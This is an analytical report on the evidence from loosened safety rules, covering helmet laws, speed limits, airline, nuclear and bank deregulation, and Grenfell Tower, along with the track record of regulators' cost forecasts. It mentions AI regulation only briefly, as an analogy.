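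The unchanged death rate is weak evidence that the repeal did no harm, because the study was too small to reliably detect the increase that its other results imply. Carter and colleagues estimated that going without a helmet raised the odds of dying in a crash by 84 percent. Given the drop in helmet use, the death rate should have risen by about 18 percent. With about 120 deaths a year, a study has roughly a one in four chance of detecting a rise of that size. The crashes after the repeal also happened on roads with slightly lower speed limits, which may have hidden part of the effect.

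Measuring deaths per crash keeps growth in riding from inflating the estimate, but it also leaves out any extra crashes. According to Claims Journal's *Michigan Helmet Use Falls After Law Change* (2013), Michigan's count of motorcycle deaths rose from 109 in 2011 to 129 in 2012. It had reached 173 by 2022, but Bridge Michigan reports that deaths in car crashes had also risen, by 19 percent since 2012, so the count ten years on is a poor guide to the repeal's effect.

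Carter and colleagues had no comparison states for Michigan, but analyses of insurance and hospital data do. IIHS's *Insurance payouts still rising for motorcyclist injuries under Michigan's weak helmet law* (2018) reports that the average payment for an injured motorcyclist rose 40 percent relative to nearby states. The new law required riders to buy more insurance if they wanted to ride without a helmet, which can raise payments by itself. An earlier analysis, which Carter and colleagues cite, accounted for changes in policy limits and found a rise of 22 percent. Hospital costs avoid this problem, and a study reported in RideApart's *Again, Repealing Motorcycle Helmet Laws Is Incredibly Stupid Because People Die* found that the repeal raised the average inpatient cost by 26 percent. It covered 19,685 patients in Michigan and four comparison states.

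### The end of the national speed limit

The United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and in December 1995 it abolished the national limit. Within a year, 23 states had raised their rural interstate limits to 70 or 75 mph.

*Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) used a regression on deaths from 1995 to 2005, by type of road, and attributed a 3.2 percent increase in road deaths to higher limits. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019), which contains the IIHS's own latest estimate, reports that increase as 12,545 deaths.

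Farmer modelled each state's yearly road deaths from 1993 to 2017, dividing by miles driven to account for growth in traffic. The model also adjusted for the general downward trend in the death rate, unemployment, the share of young people and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's highest speed limit was associated with a death rate 8.5 percent higher on interstates and freeways and 2.8 percent higher on other roads. Farmer used the model to estimate that 36,760 fewer people would have died over the 25 years if every limit had stayed at its 1993 level.

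The estimates agree fairly well where they overlap. Farmer's yearly figures for 1995–2005 add up to about 15,700 deaths, a quarter more than Friedman and colleagues found. Farmer's earlier *Relationship of traffic fatality rates to maximum state speed limits* (2017) estimated 33,000 deaths for 1995–2013, while the newer model gives about 29,000 for the same years. The main change is that the newer model controls for seat belt use instead of alcohol consumption.

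Of the 36,760 estimated deaths, 23,122 were on roads other than interstates and freeways. This part of the estimate is weaker because a state's highest speed limit usually applies to its interstates, not to those other roads. The 95 percent range for the effect on those roads is 0.9 to 4.7 percent, so the true number of deaths there could be about a third of Farmer's figure or well above it. Farmer also had no consistent data on road improvements or safety campaigns, which differ between states.

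### Did a higher limit save lives?

Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, concluded that the 1987 loosening of speed limits cut death rates. Several studies had found 15 to 22 percent more deaths or fatal crashes on the rural interstates where the limit went up, but Lave and Elias argued that these studies looked at too few roads.

Raising the 55 mph limit on rural interstates could reduce deaths by letting police chiefs move officers to drunk driving checks and more dangerous roads. The federal government could cut a state's highway funds if most of its drivers broke the 55 mph limit, so police concentrated on interstates. About 29 percent of patrol hours went to rural interstates, which had 9 percent of deaths. A 65 mph limit could also draw some drivers onto interstates from country roads, where crashes are more common. In the states that raised the limit,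 traffic on rural interstates grew 1.7 times as fast as traffic overall.

Lave and Elias compared those 40 states with the ones that stayed at 55 mph. Between 1986 and 1988, deaths per mile on all roads fell by 6.15 percent in the 40 states and 2.62 percent in the others, a difference of about 3.6 percent. Their regressions gave similar figures, from 3.4 to 5.1 percent. But the 40 states' whole advantage came in 1987, when the new limits had been in force for only part of the year. In 1988 the states that kept 55 mph improved more.

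Their most useful experiment was to take another team's model of the 1987 change and replace only the outcome:

| Outcome | Effect of the 65 mph limit |
|---|---|
| Deaths on rural interstates | Up in most states |
| Deaths on all roads in the state | No detectable change |
| Deaths per mile on all roads in the state | Down by 3.4% on average |

So whether the higher limit "saved lives" depends on why traffic grew. If traffic would have grown anyway, the third row is the right one to use, and people were safer for every mile they drove. If the higher limit caused some of the extra driving, the second row is the better guide, and it shows no drop in deaths. Florida's motorcycle registrations pose the same problem.

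The local and statewide findings can both be true, but only if the gains elsewhere were large. If deaths on rural interstates, which have about 9 percent of all deaths, rose by 20 percent, that would add 1.8 percent to the state's total. For the total to fall by 3.4 to 5.1 percent instead, deaths on all other roads would have to fall by about 6 to 8 percent, which is a lot to expect from moving some patrols and traffic. Farmer cites a reply in which IIHS notes that an increase confined to rural interstates may be too small to see in statewide totals. A statewide study that finds no increase is therefore weak evidence that rural interstates have not become more dangerous.

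Evidence from after 1995 supports the theory less well. If faster interstates drew danger away from other roads, death rates on those other roads should have fallen in states that raised limits. Farmer found them higher. This doesn't refute Lave and Elias's conclusions about 1987, when limits changed only on rural interstates and federal penalties had distorted policing. After 1995 many states also raised limits on urban interstates and other roads, which gave drivers less reason to switch roads.

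The argument also covers only deaths. Van Benthem (2015) weighs the time that drivers save against crashes, pollution and fuel. Farmer calculates that going from 65 to 70 mph saves at most 6.6 minutes per 100 miles. Traffic or weather often reduces that saving.

### What forecasters got right

Forecasters committed themselves to figures before two of these changes, and the GAO's review implies a figure for the rest.

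| Change | Forecast | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas helmets, 1997 | Death rate up 25–67% | Deaths up 21%; deaths per motorcycle down 5% |
| Texas helmets, 1997 | Death rate up 25–67% | Deaths up 31%; deaths per motorcycle up about 30% |
| Florida helmets, 2000 | Death rate up 25–67% | Deaths up 7–71%, depending on the method |
| Michigan helmets, 2012 | 22 more deaths a year | 20 more in 2012; deaths per crash unchanged |
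| End of national speed limit, 1995 | 6,400 more deaths a year | About 1,250 more in 1996 and 1,900 in 2017 |

Michigan's highway safety office made the state's forecast by extrapolating from other states' repeals, according to Claims Journal's *AAA Says ‘Yes’ Vote on Helmet Repeal will Cost Michigan $140 Million* (2004). The forecast was accurate partly by luck. The motoring organisation AAA said at the time that repeals had cut helmet use by an average of 42 percent, but in Michigan it fell by only 24 percent among riders in crashes. The office also based its forecast on about 80 deaths a year, and the annual number had risen to 109 by 2011.

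The speed limit forecast was three to five times too high. Work Truck, a trade magazine, reports that the Transportation Department predicted 6,400 extra deaths and that the political scientist Robert Yowell says they never happened. A quick check would have cast doubt on the forecast, since only 6,642 people died on all interstates and freeways in 1995. Yowell is right that the total hardly changed, rising by 248 in 1996, but Farmer estimates that it would have fallen by more than 700 without the higher limits. By that estimate, the higher limits led to more than a thousand extra deaths.

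Forecasters were good at predicting the direction of change but much worse at predicting its size. *Managing Speed*, a review for the US National Research Council, similarly says it is straightforward that limits affect speeds and safety, but not straightforward to work out how much an extra 5 mph changes the death rate. The direction is often enough for an assessor who only has to decide whether a loosening will cause more deaths, but weighing those deaths against money or time also requires the size, and the Florida estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

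Helmet forecasts worked as well as they did because the causal path is short. A law changes whether a rider puts on a helmet, and the helmet changes what happens to the rider's head. Researchers can observe the first step from the roadside and measure the second by comparing crash victims. One federal analysis found that a helmet cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 36 percent. Among injured riders in Texas, helmet use fell from 92 to 57 percent, which gives a forecast with no need for data on earlier repeals:

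risk before = 1 − 0.36 × 0.92 = 0.67

risk after = 1 − 0.36 × 0.57 = 0.79

The ratio implies 19 percent more deaths. The actual rise was 31 percent, and chance could easily account for the difference.

Speed limits also rest on known physics. The energy of a crash rises with the square of speed, so a car at 70 mph carries 16 percent more energy than one at 65. But changing a speed limit affects harm less directly, because drivers decide how closely to follow the new limit, which road to take and how much to travel, and police decide where to patrol. Each decision adds uncertainty about the size of the effect, and if Lave and Elias are right, together they can reverse its direction.

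In both cases, the effects could be seen quickly. Helmet use dropped within months, and a large state has enough deaths in a year or two to show a substantial increase. Michigan's forecasters could also learn from the states that had gone first. But seeing harm quickly does not guarantee that it can be reversed quickly. Louisiana dropped its helmet law in 1999 and restored it in 2004, but *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* cites an analysis showing that the death rate did not return to its earlier level.

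An AI rule that requires checking CV filters for bias could meet all three conditions. The path from the check to a rejection is short, a vendor can run the same applications through a checked and an unchecked filter, and rejections happen daily, so they can be counted if somebody records them. A rule against catastrophic misuse of frontier AI meets the conditions poorly, because the harm depends on what attackers decide to do, experts disagree about how much a model helps attackers, and years may pass without an attack.

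## Loosened rules on rare or slow harms: aviation, nuclear power, banking and building safety

The effect of repealing a helmet law can be visible in a state's death count within a year or two. Airliner crashes, reactor accidents, bank collapses and tower-block fires are too rare to show the effect of a rule change that quickly. Critics of airline and nuclear deregulation in the United States feared accidents that did not happen. Bank failures followed a 2018 law that relaxed the supervision of mid-sized American banks, and a disastrous tower-block fire followed British governments' delays in tightening fire guidance. People still argue about how far the rules were to blame in both cases.

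### Airlines after 1978

Between 1978 and 1983 the United States phased out its control over airlines' fares and routes. Critics predicted that competition would make airlines skimp on maintenance, bring in inexperienced carriers and replace jets with riskier commuter planes on minor routes. The safety rules themselves were not loosened, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce them. The change therefore tested whether commercial pressure erodes safety while the safety rules stay in force.

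Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse, at an average of one per airline every six years, so Rose counted every accident that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. These averaged about 1.35 a year per airline, and Rose found no rise in the accident rate after 1978.

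Rose also tested whether an airline's accident rate depended on its profits the year before, using earlier profits because a crash can itself reduce profits. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4 percent lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it isn't just that better-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The link seemed strongest at smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear link for the largest.

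So the critics' mechanism was plausible but probably weak. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by 5 percentage points, the accident rate would have risen by about 5 percent by Rose's estimate, too small a change to see in the industry's yearly totals. Rose doesn't claim that deregulation was good or bad for safety, since that would also require knowing how it affected profits.

*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) used ten more years of data and reached two different results. A test for a change in the long-run trend after 1978 found no detectable break. But when Savage fitted a trend to 1960–78 alone and extended it, the later accident rate was well above the projection. Accidents per departure fell by 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s but by only 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s. If the 1970s pace were the right baseline, deregulation would account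 for nearly half of the accidents at the end of the 1980s.

Savage thinks it is the wrong baseline, because the earlier gains came from jets and better air traffic control, and nothing comparable followed. That reading of the history seems right to me, but it is a judgement about technology that the accident counts can't confirm.

Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year and saved 200 to 300 lives on the roads, because cheaper fares drew people out of their cars. The second figure depends on how many of the new passengers would otherwise have driven. Safety rules for commuter airlines also became much stricter in 1978. These airlines had been at least six times as risky as the large ones, and the gap then narrowed greatly, partly because they switched to better aircraft. Any estimate of how much free markets contributed to this improvement has to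 subtract the effect of the stricter rules.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

From the late 1990s many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, according to Davis and Wolfram (2012). A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from its customers, but the new owners sold power at the market price and lost money whenever a reactor was idle.

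edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study in which researchers used US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power as analogies to forecast how energy deregulation would affect nuclear safety. They found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation in those industries and concluded that there was no need for excessive fear.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. The safety measures included "initiating events" (unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of these fell at the sold plants relative to the others, while the sold plants generated more electricity. In a summary for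 a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) calls the estimates noisy because such events are infrequent, and suggests that owners took better care of plants that earned them more when running.

The improvement may be smaller than that. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on initiating events and corrected what they regarded as errors of method and data. They found a much smaller effect, which was statistically insignificant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in a comment. Neither side found the decline in safety that critics had feared.

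Initiating events have the usual weaknesses of a precursor, and they are also harder to interpret here because unplanned shutdowns cost the new owners money. The count falls if the owners maintain the plant better, but it could also fall if staff become slower to shut down a reactor that ought to stop. Fires and radiation doses have this problem to a lesser degree, so it helps that they moved in the same direction.

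Hausman cautions that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that a company with limited liability doesn't bear the full cost of one. The proposed mechanism also relies on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict. Neither the airline case nor the nuclear case is evidence that a safety rule can be removed, because the safety rules stayed in place in both.

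### The 2018 bank law and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to meet tougher standards. They had to hold more easily sold assets, undergo stress tests (simulations of how they would fare in a crisis) and plan for their own failure. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed adopted a "tailoring" rule that gave most of those banks much lighter requirements.

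Supporters said that mid-sized banks posed little danger to the financial system and that rules designed for the largest banks burdened them needlessly. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Greg Becker, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, describing the bank's business as low-risk. Opponents expected the looser rules to weaken banks. Lael Brainard, a Fed governor who voted against the 2019 rule, saw little benefit to justify the added risk to financial stability. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, forecast in 2018 that the law would make the failure of a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets slightly more likely.

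SVB grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It took large deposits from technology companies, mostly above the insured limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

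In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve worked out which rules SVB would have faced without the 2018 law and the 2019 rule:

| Requirement | Under the looser rules | Under the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio: quickly saleable assets as a share of the cash a bank could lose in 30 days of stress | None yet | At least 100%. SVB had 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of about $8 billion and then $14 billion |
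| Losses on bonds that the bank might sell before they mature | Could leave them out of its capital | Had to count them, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% |
| Stress test by the Fed | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself | None after 2018 | At least once a year |

The table is based on the assumption that SVB would have behaved the same way under either set of rules, but Fed staff pointed out that it might not have. Under the old rules, SVB would have faced the full liquidity ratio because it held more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, but it could have kept its exposure below that threshold. It might also have raised more capital or chosen different assets.

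The Fed's industry-wide estimate of the effect of tailoring was a poor guide to the bank where the change mattered most. In 2019 the Fed estimated that tailoring would cut the liquid assets required of large banks by about 2 percent overall. But to meet the old requirement in February 2023, SVB would have needed about a fifth more liquid assets than it had.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review blamed SVB's managers and its supervisors as well as the rules. It said stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but would probably have made the bank more resilient. It also argued that, beyond the rule changes, a policy of reducing burdens on banks and demanding more proof from supervisors had made staff slower to act.

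### Were bad managers and slow supervisors enough?

Critics of the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure question how much looser rules and supervision contributed. The centre-right think tank American Action Forum, in *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, accepts the findings on management and supervision but blames the rest on inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. The banking blog bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, says it is not obvious that supervisors before 2017 would have caught the problems either.

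There is plenty of evidence that SVB's managers were at fault. They removed protection against rising interest rates, and when the bank failed its own liquidity tests, they changed the assumptions. Blockworks reports in *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022.

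Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned an outside review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2026. She had already called the collapse a failure of supervision and bank management (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). EconoTimes reports the main finding in *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the firm doing the review appeared to have deep ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 rule, for which Bowman had voted. The independence of the 2023 review was also open to question, because the Fed was investigating itself. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the 2023 review as rushed and limited in scope.

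The new finding doesn't settle the dispute. If supervisors knew about the weaknesses for nine months, someone still has to explain why they didn't act. Bowman's side can argue that the Fed's culture was too cautious, the 2023 reviewers can argue that policymakers had told staff to be lenient with banks of this size, and both could be right.

Even if bad management was enough to cause SVB's failure, the rules could still have mattered, because liquidity requirements exist largely because some banks have bad managers. The useful comparison is between SVB under the new rules and the same badly run bank under the old ones.

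### Grenfell Tower and the rules nobody tightened

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The public inquiry's final report on the fire, published in September 2024, described decades of failure by governments and the construction industry. In a 2001 test, panels of this kind burned violently, but officials neither published the result nor changed the guidance, which still appeared to accept panels based on a test of their surface. In 2013, a coroner asked the government to review its guidance on fire spreading up outside walls, after a fire had killed six people at Lakanal House, another London block. The government had not finished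 the review when Grenfell burned.

The inquiry concluded that one reason was the government's drive to cut regulation. From 2011, departments had to remove one existing burden on business for each new one they imposed, and this later rose to two and then three. The inquiry found that this agenda dominated the housing department's thinking so much that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded".

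Between the Lakanal and Grenfell fires, the policy of deregulation mostly stopped ministers from tightening a fire rule, rather than leading them to loosen one. An analyst using a before-and-after test would therefore have had no date to separate the two periods. Fire deaths in England had also been falling for decades, so a chart ending in 2016 would have looked reassuring, but the hazard was growing as builders put combustible panels on more towers.

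Comparing places works better. Scotland tightened its rules on cladding for new tall blocks in 2005, after a cladding fire killed a man in Irvine in 1999. After Grenfell, officials found the suspect type of panel on about 160 social housing towers in England. The Scottish government reported none on council and housing association towers in Scotland, although some private blocks there had combustible cladding. England has far more towers, and Scottish landlords may have differed in other ways, but counting towers with the panels is much more informative than counting deaths.

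### Why one disaster cannot settle the effect of one rule

Most disasters have several causes, and each may have been necessary. At Grenfell the panel manufacturer concealed test results, the designers and contractors did not check the panels properly, and local building inspectors missed the danger. The fire brigade told residents to stay in their flats until after 2.30 a.m., when it should have ordered an evacuation between 1.30 and 1.50. If fixing any one of three failures would have saved the same life, each is fully responsible for the death, and the shares of responsibility add up to 300 percent. There is therefore no good answer to what percentage of the blame belongs to deregulation, but there is one to whether people would have died without it.

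A single case also carries little statistical information. If all an assessor knows is that a loosening raised the yearly risk of a certain accident, and the accident then happens, the chance that it would not have happened under the old rule is:

chance that the loosening was decisive = (new risk − old risk) ÷ new risk

If a loosening doubles the risk of failure, the chance that it caused a given failure is 50 percent. If "slightly more likely" in the budget office's forecast meant a fifth more likely, the chance is 17 percent. So SVB's failure doesn't show that the forecast of a small effect was wrong.

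New York closed Signature Bank two days after California closed SVB. Signature had no holding company, so most of the Fed's enhanced standards would not have applied to it even before 2018. But its depositors ran partly because SVB had just collapsed, so its failure isn't independent evidence that banks fail without any loosening of the rules.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was always likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to judge, from the account alone, how likely each possible outcome had been. On average, people who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. People told instead that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 percent,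 against 21 percent among those not told the result.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran a version in 1995 that was closer to the work of an inquiry. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those deciding in advance, 24 percent thought the precaution worthwhile, while 57 percent of those told that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking it. Warning people about hindsight made no real difference.

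Investigators of SVB or Grenfell already know the outcome, like the people who knew about the flood. The 31 open findings at SVB look damning now, but to judge how damning they were in 2022, one would need to know how many banks with similar findings survived.

### Reconstructing the chain

Investigators can still learn a lot from one disaster if they ask a narrower question, namely whether the missing duty would have broken the chain of events. That involves four steps:

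1. Set out the sequence of events from documents written at the time, so that later knowledge doesn't leak in.
2. Mark the links where the removed duty would have applied.
3. Estimate the chance that the duty, obeyed as well as people really obey such duties, would have stopped the sequence there.
4. Check the reasoning against similar cases that ended without a disaster.

Stress tests seem the least likely of the loosened rules to have helped SVB. The Congressional Research Service, in *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, notes that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall. SVB was losing money because they rose. A test the bank designed itself might have caught this, but its managers had a habit of altering tests they didn't like.

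The liquidity rule would have done little on the last day, because another $8 billion to $14 billion of saleable assets is at most a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. It could have mattered earlier. By the Fed's figures, SVB would have been below the required 100 percent in every month from March 2022, a year before it failed. It would have had to change course or publish the shortfall, and its examiners could have acted on a clear breach instead of a matter of judgement. Counting bond losses in capital might also have pushed the bank to raise money in 2022, when its customers were calmer. But the old rule covered only the bonds that SVB might sell early, so it would have left out about $15 billion in losses on bonds that the bank had said it would keep.

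Suppose an investigator estimates that the liquidity rule would have had a 20 percent chance of saving the bank and the capital rule a 10 percent chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. The deposit insurer first estimated its loss on SVB at about $20 billion, so the expected loss from loosening the rules would be $5.6 billion. These percentages are invented, but people who disagree can substitute their own, which is more useful than arguing over whether deregulation "caused" the collapse.

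At Grenfell the missing rule was a clear ban on combustible cladding for tall blocks, which England introduced only in 2018. Contractors fitted the panels in 2015 and 2016, so a ban soon after the coroner's letter of 2013 would have come in time. The law already required outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the builders broke it, but they could point to confusing guidance and a misleading certificate. A plain ban on the material would have been much harder to overlook. I think it was much more likely to have prevented the fire's spread than the old liquidity rule was to have saved SVB.

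### What this means for forecasting rare harm

We can't estimate how often loosening a rule leads to disaster from these four cases, two of which ended that way. SVB and Grenfell are famous because they ended badly, and nobody holds a public inquiry when a rule is loosened and nothing happens. People also mostly remember the warnings that came true.

The cases do support paying attention to the controls that remain. Airlines and reactor owners faced new commercial pressure, but a regulator with its own rules could still ground the planes or close the plant. ValuJet, for example, had to suspend its flights in 1996 after a crash exposed its poor maintenance. At SVB, the rules and the supervision weakened together, if the Fed's 2023 review is right. At Grenfell, the manufacturer, certifiers, builders and inspectors all failed, each partly relying on the others. One policy or one bad certificate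 can undermine several safeguards together, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will badly underestimate the chance that they all fail. The same applies to the linked steps of an attack in a scenario model.

Forecasters identified the danger in the two cases that went wrong. The budget office correctly predicted the direction of the change in risk for banks, and the 2001 test had shown that the panels were dangerous. Nobody could have predicted when either disaster would come, but people could have checked other things long before, such as how many towers had the panels or how far each mid-sized bank stood below the old liquidity requirement. A forecast made before a rule is loosened should name quantities like these, and the level of each at which its author would admit being wrong.

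## Retrospective reviews and how accurate official forecasts have been

Officials seldom check their forecasts afterwards. Researchers have done so for some rules, mostly American environmental ones, and found that cost forecasts were often wrong and more often too high than too low. This matters for loosening a rule because an agency can reuse its old cost forecast as its estimate of the savings from dropping the rule. The European Commission did this when it estimated the savings from delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

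### How to do a review

A good retrospective review, whether of a rule or of its loosening, has six steps:

1. Choose what to review. Agencies' own look-backs typically deal with paperwork and with rules that draw loud complaints, as Morgenstern notes in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018). It is better to pick the rules with the most at stake and the least certain forecasts, and to add a few at random so that the results also tell us something about the rest.
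2. Find the original forecast and split it into parts: how many firms the rule covers, what they would do without it, what they will do under it, and what that costs.
3. Rebuild the baseline using what people have learned since.
4. Measure both the costs and the harm, after checking that there are enough events to reveal a change.
5. Explain the gap between forecast and outcome.
6. Publish the data and calculations, so that people who dislike the result can redo the work.

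The second step is there because a correct total can hide wrong parts. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, give an invented example of a pollution rule:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant, before and after | 100, then 25 | 50, then 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
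| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total cut in daily emissions | 7,500 | 5,000 |

A forecast of a rule's total cost can be exactly right even if there are twice as many plants as expected, each spends half as much as expected, and the rule removes a third less pollution than forecast. If officials later used the same forecast to judge a repeal, they would get the past cost right but overstate the extra pollution from the repeal by half.

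For the third step, the case studies that Morgenstern reviews used four kinds of baseline: a comparison group, an established model, the market price of tradable permits, and the baseline in the agency's own forecast. The last is the weakest. A study of household appliance efficiency standards used it and so credited the standards with every improvement in appliance design that the forecasters hadn't foreseen.

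A study of a US food safety rule had a better baseline. The rule made egg farmers control one type of salmonella that people catch almost entirely from eggs. The economist Randall Lutter compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs. The risk factors are much the same, so illnesses from the other types indicate roughly what would have happened without the rule. Lutter could not detect any effect. That doesn't prove the rule useless, but it is a reason to examine it more closely before defending it.

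Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, recommend planning the review when the agency adopts the rule. Morgenstern wants the plan to specify the outcomes, the comparison group, the data and the smallest sample that could reveal an effect. When a government loosens a rule, it should make this plan before the old requirement ends, because companies may stop keeping the necessary records once they no longer have to.

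### Who should do it

The agency that wrote a rule knows it best and holds much of the data. But Harrington and colleagues point out that agencies had neither a mandate nor an incentive to check their forecasts, and that the results could embarrass them. Independent researchers have therefore done most of the detailed studies. Academics may introduce selection bias by choosing the rules most likely to yield a publishable finding.

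Reviews can also be only partly independent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) partly paid for the study by Harrington and colleagues, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. Kopits and Wolverton work at the EPA, and three of the 28 studies that they and Fraas reviewed are their own. They all still described the agency's mistakes at length, but it would be safer for the agency to hand over its data and forecasts and let an audit office or a university choose which rules to review and do the analysis. The agency could publish a reply.

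Reviewers have to measure more than costs. In 1976 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, set a standard to protect coke oven workers. A later study found that the industry had spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants had not fully complied. A reviewer who looked only at spending would conclude that the rule had been a bargain and miss that workers had received less protection than OSHA promised.

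### The record on costs

In the published version of their paper, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with outcomes for 28 rules, most of them from the EPA and OSHA. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within 25 percent of it. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, describes similar counts by other researchers, including one by the White House budget office (OMB) in 2005 and two counts from Europe in 2006.

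| Forecasts of total cost | Compared | Too high | Too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 (some unclear) |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| EU environmental rules, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

These counts are not independent of each other. OMB, for example, took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

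The last row is also less decisive than it looks, because nine of Morgenstern's ten cost overestimates come from two programmes: the appliance standards, which cover five products, and a loan fund for sewage plants, which he counts once for each of four states. He also made 22 comparisons for benefits, where forecasts were too high in ten, too low in six and accurate in six. He calls the overall result a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, and warns against drawing statistical conclusions from so few cases. Without the appliance standards and the loan fund, only one of the three remaining cost forecasts was too high, but ten of the 13 remaining benefit forecasts were. Several of these benefit overestimates concerned rules on toxic air pollution, where researchers found little or no reduction.

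Harrington and colleagues found that most of the error in total cost forecasts came from misjudging how much a rule would change rather than what each unit of change would cost. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Agencies overestimated total costs because the rules removed less pollution than expected, so the benefits were also smaller than forecast. The exception was rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits, whose unit costs agencies consistently overestimated.

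Fraas and colleagues looked only at peer-reviewed studies of EPA rules and were more cautious. The 28 studies they found cover just 13 rules. They could assess the total cost forecasts for three of these rules, and found that two were too high and one was about right. Of the unit cost forecasts, four were probably too high and two too low. They concluded that the evidence does not show whether the EPA's forecasts generally run high or low.

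Even a long list of forecasts that were too high wouldn't prove bias, as Simpson explains. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing €50 million a year, because firms find an easy way to comply, and a 20 percent chance of costing €300 million. The expected cost is €100 million (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300). An agency that forecasts €100 million will be too high four times out of five, though its forecasts are right on average. A correct forecast of a rare harm will look too high even more often, because in most years the harm doesn't occur. Simpson could assemble only 18 usable pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and when he tested them for bias he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With 18 pairs, only a large bias would show up clearly. He thought the forecasts' inaccuracy was more important.

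### Why the forecasts missed

Baselines were wrong for eight of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues covered. In a well-known case, the American programme against acid rain, forecasters missed about two million tons of cuts in sulphur dioxide that would have happened anyway, partly because the government had deregulated the railways. Power plants therefore had less left to cut. In another case, car makers had already begun switching to low-emission paints when the EPA forecast what a rule on paint fumes would cost them.

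In ten of the 13 cases, companies also complied differently from what officials expected. Many changed their products or processes, which was often cheaper than installing the equipment in the forecast. Sometimes the different method made the rule less effective. OSHA expected factories to meet its lead standard by cleaning the air, but they mostly gave workers protective gear, and years later the air still contained extremely high levels of lead.

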